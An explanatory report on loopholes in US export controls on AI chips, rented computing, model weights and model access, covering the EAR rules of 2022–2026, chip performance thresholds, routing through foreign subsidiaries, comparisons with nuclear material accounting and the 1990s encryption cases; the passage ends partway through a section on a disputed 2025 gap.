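# Loopholes in export and transfer controls on AI chips, cloud computing and AI models

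## What the controls cover and what counts as a loophole

Export controls are laws that restrict who abroad may obtain certain goods, software and technical knowledge. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep them from China. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

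BIS justified the first chip controls, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by citing China's drive to modernise its armed forces and its policy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian technology at the military's disposal. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS made the link to AI explicit, stating that models trained on advanced chips can help people design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

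### Chips, computing time, weights and access

An AI developer needs a great deal of computation, and a government that wants to withhold it can step in at several points. It can control chips, which are physical goods that have to be shipped and installed. It can control computing time, which lets customers use chips in someone else's data center over a network (remote access). It can control model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. These fit in a file, and whoever has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Or it can control model access, where users send requests and receive answers while the provider keeps the weights.

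Owning chips, renting them and using someone else's model differ in how much the recipient gets and for how long. A company that owns chips can train whatever it likes until the hardware wears out. A company that rents chips loses access to them when the contract ends, but it can keep the weights of any model it trained. A user with access to a model gets only its answers, though enough answers can be used to train another model (distillation). Each kind of access can partly substitute for the others, so a control on one tends to push demand toward the rest. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get the chips themselves.

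### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and they require permission for particular movements of these things, most obviously exports. BIS, in *§ 734.13 Export*, counts any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" as an export, so emailing a controlled file abroad is an export. The law treats a shipment as an export to its final destination, so a server that passes through Singapore on its way to Shanghai is an export to China.

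US controls still apply after an item leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within one foreign country. A Malaysian firm that lawfully imports a server and later sells it to another firm in Malaysia may therefore need US permission for the sale.

If a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing leaves the country. This is called a deemed export. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when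 people exchange it in speech or writing.

Renting time on a distant chip doesn't move the chip or teach the customer how to make one. BIS once advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider ships and transmits nothing controlled to the user. The law firm WilmerHale quotes this advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Much of the later argument over loopholes goes back to it.

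List-based controls are the first test of whether an item needs a licence. Under these controls, BIS gives each listed item a classification number (3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them) and states the destinations for which an exporter must apply for a licence. End-use controls depend instead on what the item will be used for. BIS warns exporters that they may need a licence because of the end use or end user, even when the destination does not require one.

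List-based and end-use controls also differ in what the government must prove. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that list-based controls carry strict liability, so an unlicensed shipment breaks the law whatever the shipper believed. Many end-use controls apply only if the exporter had "knowledge", but the EAR define that word broadly enough to include awareness that something is highly probable. In July 2025 one exporter accepted a $140 million penalty in the first BIS settlement to rest on this wider meaning. A provision called General Prohibition 10 also bars anyone from buying, storing, financing, using or servicing an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. A data center operator who knowingly runs a smuggled chip therefore commits a separate violation.

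Exporters can ship items that require a licence if BIS approves their application. BIS publishes in advance whether it will review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. It also writes licence exceptions, which let exporters who meet set conditions ship without applying. BIS applied a presumption of denial to chips bound for China until January 2026, and still does for many of them.

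The EAR also apply to some goods made outside the United States, through the foreign direct product rules. These rules can cover chips such as the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American designer Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes it on the process that the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification sheet lists as 4N. The rule for advanced computing, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two parts, and a chip must satisfy both. To satisfy the first, the chip must match one of the controlled classifications and must either be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant that is such a product or whose essential equipment is. The second part concerns the chip's destination. Until January 2025 it covered chips bound for listed countries, or for companies anywhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed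 country or Macau. It now covers chips bound for any country. A chip that satisfies both parts is "subject to the EAR", and the exporter must then determine, as with any other item, whether the transaction needs a licence.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a single figure, total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it in the 2023 rule as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

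added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. One such computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI workloads consist largely of these. The 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets by convention count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet already equals 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips typically get through more operations when the numbers are shorter, and multiplying by the length evens this out: in BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

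The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and any chip at or above it falls under 3A090. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also covered if its performance density, meaning its performance per square millimetre of silicon, is at least 5.92. Separate limits apply to a further band of somewhat weaker chips.

For the SXM version of the H100, NVIDIA gives a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The number carries an asterisk, because it assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. In a datasheet with rounder figures, NVIDIA (2024) notes that the starred speeds fall by half without it, and BIS counts only performance without sparsity. So:

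- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second
- 1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16 = 15,832). The 64-bit speed gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288, but BIS uses the highest result. One H100 therefore has about 3.3 times the TPP at which control begins. Forgetting to halve the datasheet figure would give 31,664, which would wrongly put the chip above a limit that BIS introduced in 2026.

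### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and added an end-use control on items for supercomputers in China. The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, replaced the original chip parameters with simpler ones built on TPP. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners. D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Under a new headquarters test, exporters also needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

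In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which aimed to manage the spread of chips everywhere rather than only deny them to particular countries. BIS said it aimed to regulate the "global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any destination, controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models for the first time, and sorted the world into three tiers. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the tiers.

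| Tier | Members | Treatment of chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | A licence exception for most buyers with headquarters in the tier; otherwise a presumption of approval |
| 2 | All countries outside Tiers 1 and 3 | A presumption of approval until the country used up its quota, then denial |
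| 3 | Macau and the 22 D:5 countries: China, North Korea, Cambodia and Afghanistan; Iran, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon; Russia and Belarus; Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Haiti; and in Africa, Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | A presumption of denial |

The quota for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP, or roughly 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A government could double its quota by giving certain assurances to the United States. Separately from the quota, a single buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could apply for a standing authorisation, but those headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of their AI computing power there.

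Almost none of this took effect. Days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the rule, which the Commerce Department said would have "stifled American innovation" (Star Tribune, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). Legally, this was an instruction from the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, not to enforce the rule until BIS formally revoked it, though headlines called it a rescission (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morgan Lewis warned clients in February 2026 that the Trump administration or a later one could start enforcing it at any time.

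The older controls had never lapsed, though some exporters were evidently unsure. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to confirm that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023 and still did. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), the non-enforcement policy suspended only the destination-based requirements, and only for deals that involved no company from a D:5 country or Macau.

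Meanwhile the policy toward China itself had loosened. From 15 January 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the H100 fits within both limits too. The conditions are long:

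- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers.
- The total TPP of a product that goes to China and Macau may not exceed half of what has gone to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves.
- The buyer must describe its know-your-customer checks, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.
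- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, nor let military users reach the resulting models remotely.

The last two conditions extend a chip licence's restrictions to computing time, weights and model access. The relaxation is also oddly limited by geography. A Chinese company seeking H200s for a data center in Shanghai may get case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur still faces a presumption of denial, as does anyone shipping the same chips to China from outside the United States.

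BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule's provisions, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. The rule that removed them also introduced the first explicit licence requirement on chips for data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the old framework: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

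### Evasion, avoidance and authorised sharing

People use "loophole" for at least three different things, and the remedy depends on which one they mean.

Evasion is already illegal. A smuggler who sends chips to China under a false description breaks the rule, and so does a broker who invents an end user for the paperwork. Rewriting the rule would do little to stop either, because the government's problem is detecting them. Because "knowledge" has a broad meaning, evasion also covers some people who don't lie, such as a seller who sees strong signs of diversion and ships anyway.

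Avoidance is lawful because the rule does not cover the act. Under the 2023 rule, for example, 3A090 does not cover a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800. A Chinese buyer who acquires such chips in bulk has not evaded that entry, although an end-use control might still apply. More enforcement would not close this gap without a change in the rule.

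The government also authorises some transfers. The clearest example is the H200 sales, which BIS licenses knowing where the chips will go. IST argues that these sales help Chinese firms train better frontier models by giving them chips they could not otherwise obtain, and that the conditions on the sales are hard to audit once the hardware is in China. If the controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can train, licensed shipments may undermine that purpose as much as smuggled ones.

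The line between evasion and avoidance can be hard to find, and lawyers now dispute where it falls when Chinese companies rent chips abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that for years a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The 2023 rule barred exports "for" an entity with headquarters in China, without saying whether that included a chip in a third country that served a Chinese customer. BIS now says that, at least in some arrangements, the rule has covered such chips since 2023. On that reading, conduct that its participants took for avoidance was a violation all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice on computing services. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act,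 a bill that would have given it clear authority over remote access but has not passed. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed the new law.

WilmerHale nonetheless calls remote access a "critical loophole". The term suggests an oversight, but officials left some of these gaps deliberately, though critics may think they were wrong to do so. The exemption for weaker consumer chips allows ordinary trade to continue, and the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders let buyers make modest purchases without applying each time. When the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it knew this would leave most of the world without the new limits, and it said it preferred to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries".

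Whether a gap counts as a loophole depends on what one thinks the controls are for, and the government's stated purpose has changed. In 2022 BIS wrote mainly about China's military. In the H200 rule it wrote about preserving American leadership in AI, which sales to China might serve if they kept Chinese developers dependent on American chips. IST sees little sign that they do, since China's push to build its own chips appears unchanged, and it notes that Washington has yet to decide what the controls should ultimately achieve.

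## How digital goods differ from physical materials in enforcement

A government can enforce an export rule only if it can detect violations. Export enforcement developed around goods that an inspector can weigh, count or stop at a port. AI chips fit that description, but computing time, model weights and model outputs mostly don't. Enriched uranium, which fuels most power reactors and can also be used in bombs, is a useful comparison because international inspectors have tracked it for decades and many proposals for controlling AI borrow from their methods.

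| | Can an inspector count it? | Does the giver lose what the taker gains? | Must it physically cross a border? | Does use leave a trace? | Can anyone recall it, or show that it is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, by weight and enrichment, with some error | Yes | Yes, unless the state enriches its own | Yes: radiation, spent fuel, particles in the environment | Yes: a state can return it, dilute it or use it up in a reactor |
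| AI chips | Yes, one by one | Yes | Yes, unless the user rents them where they stand | Partly: a data center draws a lot of power, but this does not show what it computes | Yes, if someone can find them |
| Computing time | Yes, from the provider's records | Yes, for as long as the rental lasts | No | Yes, in the provider's logs and bills | The provider can stop the supply but cannot take back hours already used |
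| Model weights | Only the copies that the holder declares | No | No | Only on the machines that run them | No: deleting one copy proves nothing about others |
| Model outputs | Yes, at the provider's end | No | No | The provider can log the requests, but not what the user does with the answers | No |

Computing time has features of both digital and physical goods. The customer receives only data, but the time is scarce because nobody else can use a chip while one company is training a model on it. The provider also has good reason to keep exact records, if only for billing, which makes computing time easier to count than uranium. But the hours are gone once the customer has used them, so a government that learns of an improper rental a year later has nothing to seize.

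Model access is the easiest of all to cut off. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that on 12 June 2026 BIS ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. No customs service could recall a shipment of chips that quickly. But the order could not affect answers the models had already given. Hoefer also points out that the EAR are designed for one party handing an identifiable item to another, so they fit poorly with a service that anyone can call at any time. It is hard to say whether the "export" is the weights, the computation or the capability itself.

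### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states which have promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes are doing so. Each state declares its material, and the operator of each site keeps books on what arrives, what leaves and what is there. From time to time the operator stops and measures everything on hand. The inspectors then compare the measurement with the books:

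MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant begins with 500 kg, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If the operator finds only 518 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

The significance of those 2 kg depends on the kind of site. At a site that holds separate items, such as fuel assemblies in a storage pond, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, some difference is normal because instruments are imperfect and bulk processing is messy. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium.

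Whether an error of that size matters depends on how much material a bomb needs. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These quantities allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from a critical mass, the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction.

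Nuclear accounting has a weakness of its own, because someone who removes a little material at a time could hide the theft within the measurement error. If a reprocessing plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between two inventories, an uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore add up the MUF over several periods to see whether small losses keep recurring. They also compare the amount a shipper declares with the amount the receiver measures. If a drum is labelled 100 kg and the receiver finds 95 kg, someone has to explain the missing 5 kg. Seals and cameras help against cruder tricks, such as borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

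Inspectors also have to arrive in time. The IAEA estimates that a state with all the necessary equipment would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. The agency has used these estimates to decide how often to inspect.

Nuclear safeguards rely on the fact that nuclear material doesn't multiply in storage. If one site has gained 8 kg, then another site has lost it or a reactor has produced it, and either event should appear in someone's records. The same fact lets the International Atomic Energy Agency end safeguards on material once it determines that a reactor has consumed it or that nobody could practicably recover it.

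### Why a copied file leaves nothing missing

Suppose an AI developer keeps the weights of a model on one server and an intruder copies them. The inventory at the beginning was one file. Nothing came in and, as far as the books show, nothing went out. The inventory at the end is still one file, so

MUF = (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0.

Better instruments at a nuclear reprocessing plant would make a theft easier to detect because stolen material leaves a shortfall, but copying model weights leaves the original intact, so there is no shortfall to measure. Counting the copies more carefully wouldn't help much either. Developers legitimately make many copies, for backup and to serve customers from several data centers, and a complete list of authorised copies wouldn't reveal an unauthorised one on someone else's machine. Investigators can easily show that a suspect file matches the original, but they have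 to find it first. Watching a company delete weights it received improperly doesn't prove they are gone either, because the company may have another copy elsewhere.

This leaves the moment of transfer as the best chance to notice anything, and it is short. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 on its Kimi website, giving its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). If each takes up one byte, then on a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second:

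- 2.8 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes
- 2.8 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 22.4 trillion bits
- 22.4 trillion ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

The real file is smaller, at 1.56 terabytes according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and would take about 21 minutes to download. It is smaller because Moonshot stores most of the parameters in a format that uses only about four bits each. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a conversion of the model for other software, hudabey reports that 2.72 trillion parameters are stored this way and that no more precise version exists.

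Both times assume the connection runs at full speed. At 100 megabits per second, the 1.56 terabytes would take nearly 35 hours, so a developer that limits outgoing traffic gives its security staff a much better chance of stopping the transfer. Even so, an inspectorate that planned its visits around periods of a week or more would arrive long after the file had gone. The file would also fit on a portable drive, which would bypass any limit on network traffic.

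Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. Once weights are public, authorities cannot police even the brief moment of transfer. If Moonshot took the file down, everyone who had downloaded it could still use it and share it.

A copied model still needs hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the 1.56 terabytes takes about 20 of them, and serving many users takes more. This constraint is mild, because even the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance was about 1,700 H100s a year. A chip count accurate enough to catch a large training cluster could easily miss the few dozen chips needed to run a stolen model.

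### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control the spread of code before. In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, under the same list that covers military tanks, because foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), an engineer named Philip Karn asked the department in February 1994 whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with source code for encryption algorithms printed in its last part. The department said it did not, but when Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, the department classified it as a "defense article".

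Karn sued and lost. Judge Charles Richey held that the law barred courts from reviewing how the department classified an item, and that controlling the diskette did not violate Karn's right to free speech. He called the dispute a political question for Congress and the President.

The government could reasonably say that a diskette made encryption easier than printed code did, because someone using printed code has to type it in or scan it, and either method introduces mistakes. But once one person abroad had entered the code correctly, everyone else could copy the file.

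Daniel Bernstein brought a broader challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, along with a paper and a set of instructions in English. The department replied that he would need a licence for all three, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. Snuffle was partly a protest against rules that controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble an input in a way that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because anyone could use a hash function to build encryption, and his program showed how. A control list will often have this problem if it covers a piece of software but not the components needed to build it.

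President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's rules to the EAR in December 1996, but the rules still exempted printed source code and not the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. The government's lawyer confirmed at the 1997 appeal hearing that code in a book or magazine needed no licence, according to a transcript published by EFF, a digital rights group. The government nonetheless reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer. It also defined "export" to include posting encryption software online where people abroad could reach it, unless whoever posted it took adequate precautions.

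In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges found that the export rules on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that the rules targeted only what the code could do, because speech that also has a function is still protected. The majority objected largely to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, there was no deadline once an application reached the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

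According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the 1999 opinion that people often cite as having established that code is speech, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court dismissed the appeal. Bernstein went on arguing that the new rules were too strict, but in 2003 the trial judge ruled that he lacked standing to sue. In a separate case in 2000, another appeals court did hold that the First Amendment protects source code. Hoefer says the debates that followed these suits settled that the government can control intangible code. This fairly describes later practice, but the courts left more open than it suggests.

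It is also unclear how far the reasoning would apply to model weights. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to rule on compiled object code, and weights resemble object code more than something people write for one another to read. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects American courts to uphold agencies' export decisions in any case. A developer might have a better chance with the procedural complaint, since BIS gave Anthropic its June 2026 order in an unpublished letter.

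The print loophole for encryption code, at least, has no practical equivalent for model weights. At two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, Kimi K3's weights would fill about a billion pages, while the code for the encryption program Snuffle would have fit in an ordinary envelope. Their size makes weights harder to move than encryption code was, but a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could still transfer Kimi K3 in about 21 minutes.

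### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both cited the IAEA as an example for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison fails because AI is a general-purpose technology whose main uses are likely to be commercial, and it has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium for suppliers to withhold. AI also becomes more useful gradually as models improve, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

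*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Several of the proposals Hatz reviewed treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Hatz makes a more modest case for the comparison, arguing that it is useful even when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

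Baker (2023) makes the most detailed case for basing controls on chips, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker argues that checking compliance with a treaty on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as it already is for nuclear treaties. This would require preparation, most importantly ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about the same as the ones that states already accept for nuclear material, or less.

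The objection that AI chips are general-purpose seems weaker than its prominence suggests. Uranium has civilian uses too, and the IAEA allows them while counting the material and checking that it stays where the state says it is. Inspectors can also measure uranium's enrichment, and anything at 20 per cent or above belongs in a more dangerous category. Chips have no similar property to measure, and the same H100 can work on a weather forecast in the morning and a weapon design in the afternoon. Generality therefore makes end-use controls hard to enforce, but inspectors can still count chips.

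The gradual value of chips causes more trouble, because no particular number of them is a "significant quantity". Eight kilograms of plutonium is a meaningful threshold because of how bombs work, but the Diffusion Rule's limit of 1,700 H100s was an administrative choice, and 1,600 would have done nearly as well. Any such limit also becomes outdated. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released in July 2025. If that is right and other developers can match it, 680 H100s in 2026 could do what took 1,700 a year earlier. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would catch more ordinary buyers each time.

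Suppliers can withhold chips more easily when few companies make them, and AI Frontiers concedes that production is highly concentrated. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers counters that smugglers have still taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. The smuggling is good evidence that the present controls leak, but weaker evidence about whether chips can be controlled, because nobody yet monitors chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. BIS licenses exports, but no agency holds an inventory of the world's advanced chips or regularly visits data centers to check serial numbers against it.

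Accounting for chips would be easier than accounting for uranium. Chips are separate items, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. If a data center received 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, ten are missing, and the operator can't attribute the gap to measurement error. The possibility of Chinese production is more serious in the long run, because American controls don't cover chips that China designs and makes with its own technology.

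The history of nuclear inspections also shows that an accurate count at declared sites can miss material elsewhere. According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures. But an earlier version, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country. Governments responded in the 1990s by giving inspectors more information and wider access. A chip inventory that covered only declared data centers would risk missing secret ones in the same way.

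Inventory checks also cannot detect when chips are rented to a prohibited user. Every chip in a Malaysian data center could be present, with a matching serial number, while a Chinese company uses all of them over the network. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this problem misuse. A state could put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, let the reactor turn some of it into plutonium, and take it out again, while leaving all the declared fuel in place. Inspectors therefore need to know how the operator ran the reactor as well as what was in it, so they examine operating records such as the power it produced. A chip regime would likewise need records of who used the chips and for what, and possibly technical checks on the chips themselves. Unlike plutonium, which has to leave the reactor site as a physical object, a newly trained model can leave the data center as a file.

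Cremean argues that export controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when agencies run them efficiently, and that many controls on software would not work at all. The evidence on copying supports the claim about software, at least once weights have left their developer. The value of hardware controls depends on their purpose. They can make large-scale training in China slower and more expensive, but they cannot keep a capability out of the country permanently. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls gain time.

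The largest difference from the nuclear case is whether states have agreed to inspections, which has little to do with the properties of chips. Baker is writing about treaties, under which states declare what they have and let inspectors in. The United States imposes its chip controls on other countries, and China has not agreed to let anyone count the chips in its data centers. Even the laboratory tests in the H200 rule take place before shipment. An accounting system would have a better chance in countries such as Malaysia, where data center operators want American chips badly enough that Washington could make inspections a condition of sale.

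## Buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can try to buy them in another country. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. It registers a subsidiary in Malaysia and leases space in a data center there. The subsidiary orders servers containing the chips, a supplier delivers them to Malaysia, and engineers in Shenzhen use them over the network. The chips never enter China, so the shipping forms can truthfully list Malaysia as the destination.

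Until November 2026 exporters in practice needed no licence to send such chips to an ordinary Malaysian company, but they did need one to send them to the subsidiary, because of the headquarters test. The Shenzhen company can instead look for a buyer it does not own. A separate firm in Singapore buys the chips and either puts them in the same Malaysian data center and rents them to the Shenzhen company, or ships them on to China. The supplier sees much the same order from this firm as from the subsidiary, because both are Southeast Asian companies buying servers.

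Export controls still apply to goods sent to China through a third country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to its own subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and then on to China. The Chinese customer was on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that exporters cannot supply without a special licence. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the machines' value of about $126 million. Buying chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia is harder to challenge because the chips stay there.

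### Destination, headquarters and ownership

BIS has used three criteria in its export rules: where the goods are going, where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, and how much of the buyer a restricted company owns.

| Basis of the rule | When an exporter needs a licence | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The chips are going to one of about 40 countries (BIS added five more in November 2026) | Chinese subsidiaries in all other countries |
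| Headquarters | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going | Independent firms that rent or resell chips to Chinese companies, and firms that Chinese interests control without a Chinese parent company |
| Ownership share (suspended) | Parties on the Entity List own at least half of a foreign buyer | Smaller stakes, control through board seats or contracts, American companies, and Chinese companies with no listed owner |

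Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the figure of about 40 countries. Destination is the easiest of these for an exporter to check, but an address in Kuala Lumpur doesn't show who owns the company there.

The headquarters test works well for a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese company, since the exporter can trace its parent companies back to China. It works less well when the ultimate owner is a person, because BIS worded the test around where companies have their headquarters. If a Chinese citizen directly owns a Singapore firm, the exporter may find no Chinese parent company. BIS could still argue that the firm's real headquarters is in China if its managers run it from there.

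The ownership test comes from the affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September 2025 and soon suspended. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how ownership is counted. Stakes held by listed parties add up, so the rule covers a foreign company if one listed party holds 30 per cent of it and another holds 20. The rule also covers companies further down an ownership chain. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the rule covers C even though the listed company's indirect share of it is only 25 per cent. A direct 25 per cent stake would not by itself bring C under the rule. BIS would treat a significant minority stake only as a warning sign that the exporter has to look into.

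The headquarters test and the affiliates rule also apply to different companies and goods. The headquarters test covers advanced chips and related items, and applies to every company based in China, whether or not BIS or another authority has listed it. The affiliates rule applies only to affiliates of parties that BIS or certain other authorities have listed, but the restrictions it extends to them can cover much more ordinary goods. The affiliates rule adds little to the headquarters test when Nvidia's best chips are sold to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. It would matter more for weaker chips, or for a listed company headquartered outside the D:5 countries and Macau.

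### The disputed gap of May 2025

In 2026 BIS and its critics disagreed about whether the headquarters test had been in force for the previous year. The confusion arose from a redrafting that BIS described in its guidance of 31 May 2026. In 2023 BIS had put the test in § 744.23 of the EAR, which covers end uses and end users. The Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, to § 742.6, where it also put its worldwide licence requirement. So when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the test for those chips was in a paragraph that BIS had apparently just told exporters to ignore.

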